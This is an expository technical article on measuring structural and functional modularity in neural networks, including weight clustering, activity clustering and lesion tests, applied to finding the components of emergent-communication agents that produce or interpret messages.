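# Structural and functional modularity in neural networks, and how to locate the parts of an agent that produce or interpret messages

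## What it would mean for part of an agent to be dedicated to communication

A neural network is modular to the extent that it divides into parts that work more or less independently. The division can be structural, where groups of units are densely connected among themselves and sparsely connected to the rest, or functional, where different parts carry out different tasks. Engineers usually make the two coincide in machines they design, but they may not coincide in a network that has learned its own solution. An artificial agent that exchanges messages may have parts dedicated to producing and interpreting them, or it may use the same parts for this as for everything else.

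The foraging agent in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) moves about a grid and sees only part of it. At every time step, its network receives this partial view, the agent's position, and the message its partner sent one step earlier, which is an integer from 0 to 3. The network turns these into one internal state, from which it computes probabilities for the next move, probabilities for the next message, and, for training, an estimate of future reward. All the agents share one architecture, but each starts from its own random weights, so two agents that behave alike may still differ internally.

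### Units, weights and the hidden state

A *unit* is any piece of a network that an experimenter can read or change as a single item. In a small network it is one neuron. In an image classifier it may be a channel, which detects the same pattern at every position in the image, and in a language model it may be an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. A unit's *activation* is its numerical value for a given input. A *weight* is the strength of a connection between two units. The network multiplies the sending unit's activation by the weight and adds the result to the receiving unit's other inputs. Training changes the weights. Afterwards they stay fixed, and only the activations vary between inputs. The *hidden state* is the list of activations of the units between input and output.

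A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back to itself at the next time step, which gives it a memory. A minimal recurrent agent that acts and communicates looks like this:

$$h_t = f(W_o\,o_t + W_m\,m_{t-1} + U\,h_{t-1} + b)$$

$$\text{action} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(V_a h_t), \qquad \text{message} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(V_m h_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes, $m_{t-1}$ is the message it has just received, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $b$ is a constant. The function $f$ is simple and nonlinear, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The matrix $W_m$ carries only incoming messages, and $V_m$ affects only outgoing ones. Even an untrained agent with random weights has both matrices, so the network trivially has parts for communication at its input and output. The open question is whether any part of $U$ or $h_t$ is also dedicated to communication, since the designer did not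 divide them.

### Speakers, listeners and their games

The agent that sends a message is the *speaker* and the agent that receives it is the *listener*. One agent may do both, as the foragers do. The standard experiment is the *referential game*, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, traces it to a signalling game of the philosopher David Lewis. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a version with photographs. The speaker receives two images from a stock of about 500 categories, one of them marked as the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The listener receives the symbol and the same two images in random order. If it points to the target, both agents earn reward.

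*Emergent communication* is signalling that agents develop in training because it earns reward, without being given a language or told what any symbol means. *SANEmerg* (2026) describes the general case, in which each agent must arrive at a convention that maps its local observations to signals, and its success depends on its action, the state it observes and the messages it receives.

The kind of channel affects what counts as one agent. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a continuous channel, over which agents send vectors of real numbers, acts as another layer in a single large network, because the training signal can pass back through it from listener to speaker. The speaker's last layers and the listener's first ones may therefore have been shaped together, like neighbouring layers in any network. Discrete symbols block the training signal, so each agent learns from reward alone and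 treats the other as part of its environment.

### Wiring and work

*Structural modularity* is the degree to which a network divides into groups of neurons with dense connections within groups and sparse connections between them. To measure it, researchers treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines the usual score, Q, as the share of connections that fall within groups minus the share that would fall there if the connections were random. A score near zero means that the share within groups is about what chance would produce.

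*Functional specialisation* is the degree to which a part of a network serves one task and not others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as a function consistently recruiting only a sub-component of the system. To find out whether a part is specialised, an experimenter has to observe the network as it runs, or damage it and see what fails, because the wiring diagram alone doesn't show which tasks a part serves.

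Structural and functional modularity can each occur without the other. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons and gave each module its own handwritten digit. The modules specialised only weakly, even when Q, the measure of structural modularity, was above 0.4. The maximum Q for two equal modules is 0.5, and by the paper's formula a score of 0.4 means that about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules is present.

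Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, found the opposite. They trained a recurrent network, with gates that control what it remembers, to recover two chaotic signals from their sum, and penalised statistical dependence between one half of the hidden units and the other. When they left out the usual penalty on large weights, the activity still split into two groups, with an average Q of 0.380 for the correlations between units. The weights between those units scored only 0.013, which is close to no grouping. The halves also differed in which output signal they followed, by 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this varied a good deal between runs. This evidence is correlational, because Tomoda and colleagues did not damage one half to see which signal the network lost.

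A part of a network can also be a *subspace*, a set of directions in the joint activity of many neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, report recurrent networks in which no group of neurons is specialised but two tasks depend on different subspaces. Below, "component" means either a group of units or a subspace.

### Three conditions for a dedicated component

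A *dedicated component* is a part of an agent that meets three conditions, each of which comes in degrees. It carries message content, so its activity varies with what the message is about (content). The agent needs it to communicate (necessity), and the agent's other tasks do not need it (exclusivity).

In a game from *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), two agents each hold a private state with three possible values, and each observes its own state only at the first of ten steps. At every step, an agent must take one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. It can choose the first action without any message, but it needs information from its partner to choose the second.

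The units that keep an agent's own state in memory hold exactly what the partner needs to know, and without them the agent would have nothing to report. But the agent also needs them to act on its own state, so they fail exclusivity unless the network keeps a second copy for speaking. Units that store the partner's state are more likely to meet exclusivity, since only the partner-dependent action requires them. Speaking is also penalized in this game, so a network might develop a unit that switches speech on and off. Removing that unit would ruin communication and spare the agent's action on its own state, so it would have necessity and exclusivity, but it might hold no information about the private state and so lack content. A unit could also hold a perfect copy of the content that no later part of the network reads, in which case it would have content without necessity. These possibilities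 follow from the rules of the game, and only an experiment can show which arrangement a trained agent has.

An experimenter who looks for units that carry a message's content may be wrong about what the messages mean. Lazaridou and Baroni report a test in which Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the photograph game and then replaced the photographs with random noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the training pictures. They were probably using their symbols to compare shallow visual properties of the two images, so an experimenter searching for units that carry "dog" or "car" would have been looking for something the code did not contain.

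The choice of task matters more than the method when testing for exclusivity. In a pure referential game, communication is the agent's whole purpose, so there is no other task that could remain unaffected, and the condition is trivially met. The condition becomes meaningful when the agent also forages, navigates or remembers, provided that it can do some of this work without messages. Even then, the result applies only to the tasks tested.

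### Producing and interpreting

An agent that both speaks and listens might use one component for both jobs, a separate component for each, or no dedicated component. Peters and colleagues describe communication as a cycle. The speaker forms a meaning from its goal and its model of the world, then produces an utterance. The listener comprehends the utterance, interprets it through its own model of the world, and acts. Production and comprehension are separate steps in this cycle. The world models are not specific to language, so a component of one will be active during communication without being dedicated to it.

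The classic precedent for separate parts that produce and interpret messages comes from human neurology. Béna (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, recounts that in 1861 Paul Broca described a patient with frontal-lobe damage who could say only the syllable "tan" but still understood speech. Soon afterwards, Carl Wernicke found that damage to the left temporal lobe impaired comprehension but left speech production intact. These cases are not evidence about artificial agents, which do not inherit brain anatomy, but the behaviour of some agents hints that their communicative machinery can also divide. In another experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, two agents discussed which of two tools suited a fruit, with one describing the fruit and the other the tools. Either agent could take either role, and the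 same agent came to use different codes for the same meanings depending on its role. An agent that can use two codes for speaking may also use one code to speak and interpret messages in another.

The cases of Broca and Wernicke together form a *double dissociation*, in which damage to part A impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to part B does the reverse. A single dissociation is only half of this pattern, and a difference in fragility between the tasks could explain it. Suppose that removing some units disrupts an agent's messages but not its navigation. Messages may simply be more fragile, so that equal damage anywhere would have had the same effect. If removing other units disrupts navigation but not messages, this explanation can't account for both results. Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the gold standard in neuroscience because it establishes that two functions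 rely on separable machinery, rather than merely activating different populations. Béna notes that critics have questioned what even double dissociations prove about causes.

Testing a communicating agent involves two separate contrasts, one between communication and the agent's other work and one between producing messages and interpreting them. Both need an undamaged partner, because if the speaker and listener have the same damage, the experimenter can't tell which one failed. To test production, the experimenter pairs a damaged speaker with an intact listener and counts the listener's errors, since a fault in the speaker shows up in the listener's choices. To test interpretation, an intact speaker sends messages to a damaged listener. A double dissociation shows only that a part is necessary for a function and exclusive to it, so even a part that just switches speech on and off could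 take part in a perfect one.

### Built in or learned

Many agents have a part dedicated to messages because their designers built one in. Lazaridou and Baroni describe the typical agent as having one network that processes images, one that generates a sequence of symbols, and one that turns an incoming sequence into an internal representation. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its agents a separate message encoder based on the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Removing the symbol generator from an agent of the typical design stops it from producing messages but leaves its image processing intact. Such an agent may meet all three conditions, but testing them only confirms what the experimenter already knew from the design.

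Béna classifies research on modularity along two axes. The first separates physical from functional modularity, or roughly how a network is wired from what its parts do. The second separates modularity that the experimenter or the environment imposes from modularity that emerges and can be measured afterwards. For communicating agents, the two axes give four cases.

| | Physical | Functional |
|---|---|---|
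| Imposed | A separate message encoder; a mask that deletes connections between two groups of units | A task that the agent can solve only with its partner's information |
| Emergent | Clusters in the trained weights | A part of the hidden state that comes to serve messages and little else |

Béna calls researchers who build modules in "Architects" and those who look for the conditions under which modules arise "Emergentists". The same quantity can be an imposed condition in one experiment and a finding in another. For example, Q is imposed when a mask fixes the connections in advance, but it is a finding when training could form clusters or not. Only the bottom row of the table can show that an agent *developed* a component for communication.

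Researchers still have to test what a built-in module learns, even though they already know that it exists and where it is in the network. For example, in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the encoder's messages in one combat scenario differed from those in the others, probably because fewer agents took part in the exchange.

Some designs fall between the two rows. Tomoda and colleagues let training set every weight, but they chose the two halves of the network beforehand and penalised any dependence between them. Training determined only which half followed which signal. Similarly, if an agent were trained with a penalty that pushed its message-related activity away from the rest, finding two groups in it would show that the penalty worked. Testing whether communication produces such a division by itself would require an agent trained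 without the penalty. The foraging agent is a better place to look for a division that arises without a penalty, because its message and action outputs draw on the same hidden state.

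## Finding clusters in the weight graph

To find out whether an agent's hidden state divides into parts, an experimenter can start with the trained weights, which can be read in full without running the network or choosing inputs. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) set out a method in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that several later studies have adapted. They turned image classifiers into graphs, divided each graph into groups with a standard algorithm called spectral clustering, and did the same with shuffled copies of the weights for comparison.

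### From weights to groups

In the graph of a fully connected network, the nodes are neurons, including the input pixels and the outputs. Each edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the nodes are channels. One channel feeds another through a small grid of weights called a kernel slice, and the weight of the edge between them is the grid's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

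A matrix $A$ holds all the edges, with $A_{ij}$ as the edge between units $i$ and $j$. The degree $d_i$ of a unit is the sum of its edges, and the volume of a group is the sum of its units' degrees. For a division into $k$ groups, the *normalised cut*, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that lead out of group $X_i$. Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, so the n-cut divided by $k$ is the average share. A low n-cut means a clean division.

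Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for a large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier, approximate problem:

1. Compute the normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D-A)$, where $D$ is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, and those with small eigenvalues assign similar numbers to strongly connected units.
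3. Treat the $k$ numbers that belong to a unit as its coordinates in a $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points.

### A network of four units

Suppose a network has units $a_1$ and $a_2$ in one layer and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the next. The edges $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ have weight 4, and the edges $a_1b_2$ and $a_2b_1$ have weight 1. Every unit then has degree 5. If the groups are $\{a_1,b_1\}$ and $\{a_2,b_2\}$, each has volume 10 and a total edge weight of 2 leading out of it, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. The algorithm finds this division from the second eigenvector, which has the value +1 for $a_1$ and $b_1$ and −1 for $a_2$ and $b_2$. The first eigenvector has the same value for all four units, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

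If we shuffle the same four weights so that $a_1$ has both 4s and $a_2$ has both 1s, the best division puts $a_1$ with one of the second-layer units and $a_2$ with the other. The edges between the two groups have a total weight of 5, and the groups have volumes 13 and 7, which gives 5/13 + 5/7, or about 1.10. The difference between 0.4 and 1.10 comes entirely from how the weights are arranged.

Filan and colleagues call the n-cut a measure of *absolute* clusterability. *Relative* clusterability is how far a network's n-cut falls below those of its shuffles. The comparison is necessary because uneven weights produce some clustering by chance, especially when most weights are zero. The comparison also requires a reasonably large network. In the example, two of the six ways to arrange two 4s and two 1s give an n-cut of 0.4, so no result from a network this small could be statistically significant.

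Q needs no shuffled copies, because its chance level is built in. The network scientist Mark Newman helped to develop the score, and *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare words, gives its standard formula, which in the notation used here is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $2m$ is the sum of all degrees, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two units share a group and 0 otherwise. The chance level, $d_i d_j/2m$, is the weight expected between two units if connections were random but every unit kept its degree. In the first network, 80 percent of the edge weight lies within the pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so Q is 0.3. In the shuffled network, every division has a negative Q, so the best score is 0, obtained by leaving all four units in one group.

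Maximising Q therefore also settles the number of groups, whereas the n-cut requires the experimenter to choose $k$. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) chooses $k$ by listing the Laplacian's eigenvalues in order and finding the largest gap. In the first network, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1.6 and 2, and the largest gap follows the second, which suggests two groups. Q also works on graphs that connect units with similar activity, as in *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022).

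### What Filan and colleagues found

In their main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). After ordinary training, they pruned the networks by setting a growing share of the weights to zero until only 10 percent remained. They then divided each network into 12 groups and compared it with 50 shuffles. They did the same for a small convolutional network and for VGG, a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Some results are below, with n-cuts averaged over five training runs.

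| Network and training | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, L1 penalty and pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
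| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the fully connected networks, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered it further. The effect of dropout is surprising, because dropout should make each neuron rely on many others. Even the most clusterable of these networks were far from cleanly divided. Their n-cut was 8.35 over 12 groups, so about 70 percent of an average group's edge weight left the group, compared with roughly 86 percent before training. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), likewise describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

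The result disappears easily, as the other rows show. Pruned networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, were much less clusterable than their shuffles. Some of this difference may be an artefact: if shuffling the weights of L1 networks detaches small groups of neurons, that would explain the shuffles' very low n-cuts. With a related penalty, L2, Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had almost detached from the rest, and they retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly higher. Pruning did not produce relative clusterability in the small convolutional network, and VGG needed dropout as well as pruning.

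Filan and colleagues also tested six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 100 shuffles each. Every classifier had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its shuffles. But the shuffles of large networks vary little, so a small difference can be statistically significant. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, less than 2 percent below the average of 4.185 for its shuffles. For VGG-16 the difference was about 5 percent.

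Searching for a communication module by dividing the network into two groups ($k=2$), communication and everything else, might miss structure that a finer division would reveal. The fully connected networks gave similar results with 4, 7, 10 or 12 groups, but with two groups none of the 40 networks tested was significantly clusterable. After a finer division, the experimenter would have to work out which of the smaller groups belong together.

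### Why the clusters form

Pruning alone does not account for the clusters. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels that the networks couldn't learn, the pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles. On a smaller random dataset, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and each of the ten had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The researchers also shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning, which kept the pattern of zeros the same, and trained networks were more clusterable than these shuffles too. Learning therefore affects both which connections survive and how strong they are.

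Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one dataset, "halves-diff", the digits were chosen independently and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately before combining the results. In the control, "halves-same", both digits belonged to the same class and the answer was that class. After pruning, the halves-diff networks scored 0.72 below their shuffles on average, and the halves-same networks only 0.11 below. With pictures of clothing, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, so the effect was much weaker. These scores also don't measure whether any cluster handled the left or right image.

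Another experiment more closely resembles an agent that receives both observations and messages. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If different regions of a network specialised in different types of input, training on the mixture should have given a lower n-cut than training on either dataset alone. But the mixture's n-cut was 7.96 or 8.26, depending on how the labels were assigned, which is between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits. The line images are artificial, and they doubt how far the result generalises. Still, it gives little reason to expect that an agent will develop a separate cluster for messages just because they are a different kind of input.

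### Training a network to have clusters

Researchers can also train networks to form clusters. A graph is easy to divide when the first few eigenvalues of its Laplacian are small, so Filan and colleagues added a training penalty on the second, third and fourth. In small fully connected networks trained with pruning, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, compared with four without the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent. Without pruning, the penalty also lowered the n-cut, but the resulting networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffles (8.93 against 8.14).

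Filan and colleagues got better results with a method that takes less computation. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled networks, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

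In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every neuron a position in space and penalised the network for the length of its connections. Ordinary training is unaffected by where a neuron sits within its layer, but with this penalty, connected neurons end up close together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, which is how communicating agents are usually trained, and adds methods for extracting the modules and characterising what they do.

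In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether training networks to be modular makes them easier to understand. They measured modularity as the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. When they split a convolutional network trained normally on CIFAR-10 into two clusters, it scored only 0.6, while an arbitrary split would score 0.5. They then assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily and rewarded the network during training for keeping its weights inside them. A one-layer transformer trained this way could learn modular addition perfectly with no connections between clusters in any component. They also applied the method to convolutional networks and to the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma.

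In tests that switched clusters on and off, the clusters were no more specialised than those in ordinary networks. Training for clusters did make circuits smaller. On CIFAR-10, the part of the network needed to recognise a class had on average 61 percent more parameters in the ordinary model than in the clustered one. Golechha and colleagues measured this only in their simpler models. Separating the network into clusters therefore changed how it computed without giving each cluster its own function, much as Béna and Goodman found with their two-module networks.

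### Transformers

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applied Filan and colleagues' method to DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang treated the feedforward part of each block as a separate graph, divided it into 12 clusters and measured how far the n-cut fell below the average for 20 shuffled versions of the graph. The gap was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 after pruning 70 percent of the weights and 1.03 after pruning 90 percent. When the shuffles kept the deleted weights in their original positions, the gap at 70 percent was 0.33, so most of the added structure came from the pattern of deleted weights.

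So the early finding about pruning holds in a much larger and newer type of network. There is less support for the hope behind it, that modular weights would make a network easier to understand. Zhang also looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about a single class. On average, this set contained 15.0 percent of the nodes in the original model and 15.8 percent in both the 70 and the 90 percent pruned models, retrained on labels. Pruning also did not reduce the overlap between the sets for different classes. Golechha and colleagues did get smaller circuits, and Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around modular weights from the start, while pruning only removes weights from an existing computation.

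Attention heads need a different kind of graph, because no single weight connects one head to another. Each head adds its output to a shared vector, the *residual stream*, and later heads read from it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computes an edge between two components from the matrix $W$ through which one writes and the matrix $R$ through which the other reads:

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

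The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is zero if the reader reads from none of the directions in which the writer writes. If either component's directions were rotated at random, $C^2$ would average $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the shared vector. This average serves as the chance baseline in place of the shuffled weights.

Wang mapped how attention heads pass information to one another within each of seven language models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In 70 to 89 percent of head pairs, the coupling was either much stronger or much weaker than expected by chance. The heads also formed communities. One contained all five known induction heads, which let a model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and removing this community destroyed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy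 in this way. This is much better evidence for weight clustering than a low n-cut, because Wang built the map without targeting any particular behaviour and still found a group with a recognisable function, though confirming that function required removing the group.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that modular structure also appeared during training in the weights of a language model with a brain-inspired design. Part of the evidence is that a few neurons had far more connections than the rest. That pattern is compatible with modules, but it could also come from a densely connected core with a sparse periphery. The paper's picture of the network suggests this second structure.

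### What the weight graph leaves out

The graph of Filan and colleagues uses absolute values, so a connection of −4 looks the same as one of +4. A unit that suppresses an agent's messages and a unit that triggers them could therefore land in the same cluster. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of Q that keeps the sign and direction of each connection. It computes one score from the positive weights and another from the negative weights, then subtracts the second from the first:

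$$Q_{\text{signed}}=Q^{+}-Q^{-}$$

Direction matters in a recurrent agent because unit $i$ may strongly affect unit $j$ with little influence in return. Keeping the signs does not always help, because inhibition inside a group lowers $Q_{\text{signed}}$. A group of units that work by suppressing one another would score badly even if it had no connections to the rest of the network.

The graph omits biases, the constants added to each unit's input. A large negative bias can keep a unit inactive even when its connections are strong. Biases may also affect whether clusters form. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, networks developed modular weights under a penalty based on noise in neurons, and the experiments suggest that biases and nonlinear units were both essential for this.

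The scale of the weights causes another problem. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit, along with its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but it changes the graph's edge weights and so may change the n-cut. Filan and colleagues rescaled the weights when they trained for clusterability, so that such changes of scale couldn't improve the n-cut.

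A weight also has no effect unless a signal passes through it. The foraging agent can receive four different messages. If its partner never sends one of them, the weights from that input still add edges to the graph. Wang similarly notes that the map of language models shows the channels that the weights permit, not the signals that pass through them.

Clustering the foraging agent's weights could at most suggest candidates for the parts that handle messages. If the graph included the agent's inputs and outputs, the experimenter might find a cluster that contained the message outputs and had few connections to the movement outputs. The experimenter would then have a reason to damage that cluster and see what the agent could no longer do. The clustering alone would not show what the cluster represents or whether the agent needs it. The method could also miss units that work together. Two neurons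 in the same layer of a feedforward network have no edge between them, so the algorithm can group them only through shared neighbours, even if they respond identically to every input.

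## Clustering units by their activity

Units that respond alike are easy to match by their activity, even if no edge joins them. To group units this way, an experimenter runs the trained network on a chosen set of inputs and records every unit's activation in a table, with a row for each unit and a column for each input. The experimenter then computes the similarity of each pair of rows and gives these similarities to a clustering algorithm, which can be the same one that divides a weight graph.

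The choice of inputs limits what the clusters can distinguish. Suppose that a forager's partner always sends message 2 when the forager can see food to its north. A unit that responds to the message and a unit that responds to the food will then have identical rows. Clustering can separate them only if some inputs include the message without the food, or the food without the message.

### What drives a unit and what it affects

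The clusters also depend on how similarity is measured. For example, an agent might have four hidden units. Its own state and its partner's message are independent, and each is either +1 or −1. Units 1 and 2 copy the agent's state, and units 3 and 4 copy the partner's message. Units 1 and 3 feed the movement output, and units 2 and 4 feed the message output.

In this example with four units, unit 1's activations match unit 2's and unit 3's match unit 4's, while all other pairs are uncorrelated. Grouping the units by what they affect instead puts unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4. Both methods give completely separate groups, with a modularity (Q) of 0.5, but no pair is grouped together by both. We can find the units that respond to incoming messages by comparing activations, and the units that shape outgoing messages by comparing effects.

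Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested how much this matters in trained networks in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They call a measure *upstream* if it compares what drives two units and *downstream* if it compares what the units affect, and they defined two of each:

| Measure | Kind | Two units are similar if | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations vary together across inputs | $\frac{1}{K-1}\left\lvert\sum_k (h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i)(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j)\right\rvert$ |
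| Input sensitivity | Upstream | the same small changes to an input affect both | $\frac{1}{K}\left\lvert\sum_k \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_k}\cdot\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_k}\right\rvert$ |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | small changes to either affect the same outputs | $\frac{1}{K}\left\lvert\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right\rvert$ |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other's activity | $\frac{1}{K}\left\lvert\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right\rvert$ |

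Here $x_k$ is one of $K$ inputs, $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $y$ is the network's output and $L$ is the loss, the error that training reduces. Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides $S_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ so that a few highly variable units can't dominate the result. There are eight measures in total.

Lange and colleagues applied these measures to 249 networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks differed in their weight penalties and in the amount of dropout during training. For each measure and layer, the researchers looked for the division with the highest Q, which rarely had more than six clusters. They then scored how well the divisions from different measures agreed.

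Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give broadly the same clusters. The upstream measures usually agreed with one another, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. In these networks, then, units that respond to similar inputs often affect the output differently. The networks were small and trained only to recognize digits, and Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that this task has a meaningful modular solution.

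They also ran the analysis on 500 untrained networks. The downstream measures agreed with one another about as well before training as after, so their agreement is poor evidence that a network has learned to divide its work. The upstream measures agreed only after training.

Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why Filan and colleagues found that weights were more clustered after dropout. A high Q can therefore come from redundancy without any division of labour.

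### Fractional task variance

Another approach is to compare how much a unit's activity varies in different tasks. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks adapted from experiments on animals. In some tasks the network had to respond towards a stimulus or away from it, and in others it had to choose the stronger of two stimuli, or remember a stimulus and compare it with a later one. For each unit $i$ and task $A$, they computed the *task variance*:

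$$TV_i(A)=\big\langle\,[\,r_i(j,t)-\langle r_i(j',t)\rangle_{j'}\,]^2\,\big\rangle_{j,t}$$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time $t$ when the network sees stimulus $j$. The formula takes the variance across stimuli at each moment and averages it over time. It measures how strongly the unit responds to differences between stimuli, whatever those differences are. To compare two tasks, Yang and colleagues used the *fractional task variance*, or FTV:

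$$FTV_i(A,B)=\frac{TV_i(A)-TV_i(B)}{TV_i(A)+TV_i(B)}$$

A unit with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B has an FTV of (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A score of +1 means that the unit varies only in task A, −1 means only in task B, and 0 means equally in both. Variances of 0.009 and 0.001 also give 0.8, so a unit that hardly varies can look highly specialised. Yang and colleagues left out units whose variances across all tasks added up to less than 0.001.

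Grouping units by their variances on all 20 tasks produced about 15 clusters in the paper's main example. One was specialised for tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Another was active when the network compared stimuli, whether they were shown together or separated by a delay. This suggests that the clusters corresponded more to steps that several tasks share, such as making a comparison, than to individual tasks.

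Yang and colleagues then examined two tasks in which the network received two kinds of stimulus and had to ignore one. The FTV separated most units into three groups, one for each task and one shared. When they silenced the group for the first task, the network failed that task but still did the others. Silencing the second task's group made the network fail the second task, and silencing the shared group impaired every decision task they tested. In this network, clustering by activity found the right units, but the evidence that the network needed them came from silencing them.

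Networks that learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning, had many more units whose activity varied equally in these two tasks than networks that learned the tasks together. An agent that learns to forage before it learns to communicate might therefore show less specialisation than one that learns both together, though this work did not include communicating agents.

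The activation function had an even larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings and compared those that learned all the tasks. More than 80 percent of the networks with softplus or ReLU units, whose activation can grow without limit, had over five clusters. About 80 percent of the networks with tanh or rectified tanh units, whose activation levels off, had only two, the minimum the algorithm allowed. Saha and colleagues trained new networks on 11 of these tasks and compared two of them by FTV. In softplus networks, 74 percent of the units were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30 percent in tanh networks. The tanh networks still separated the tasks by subspace.

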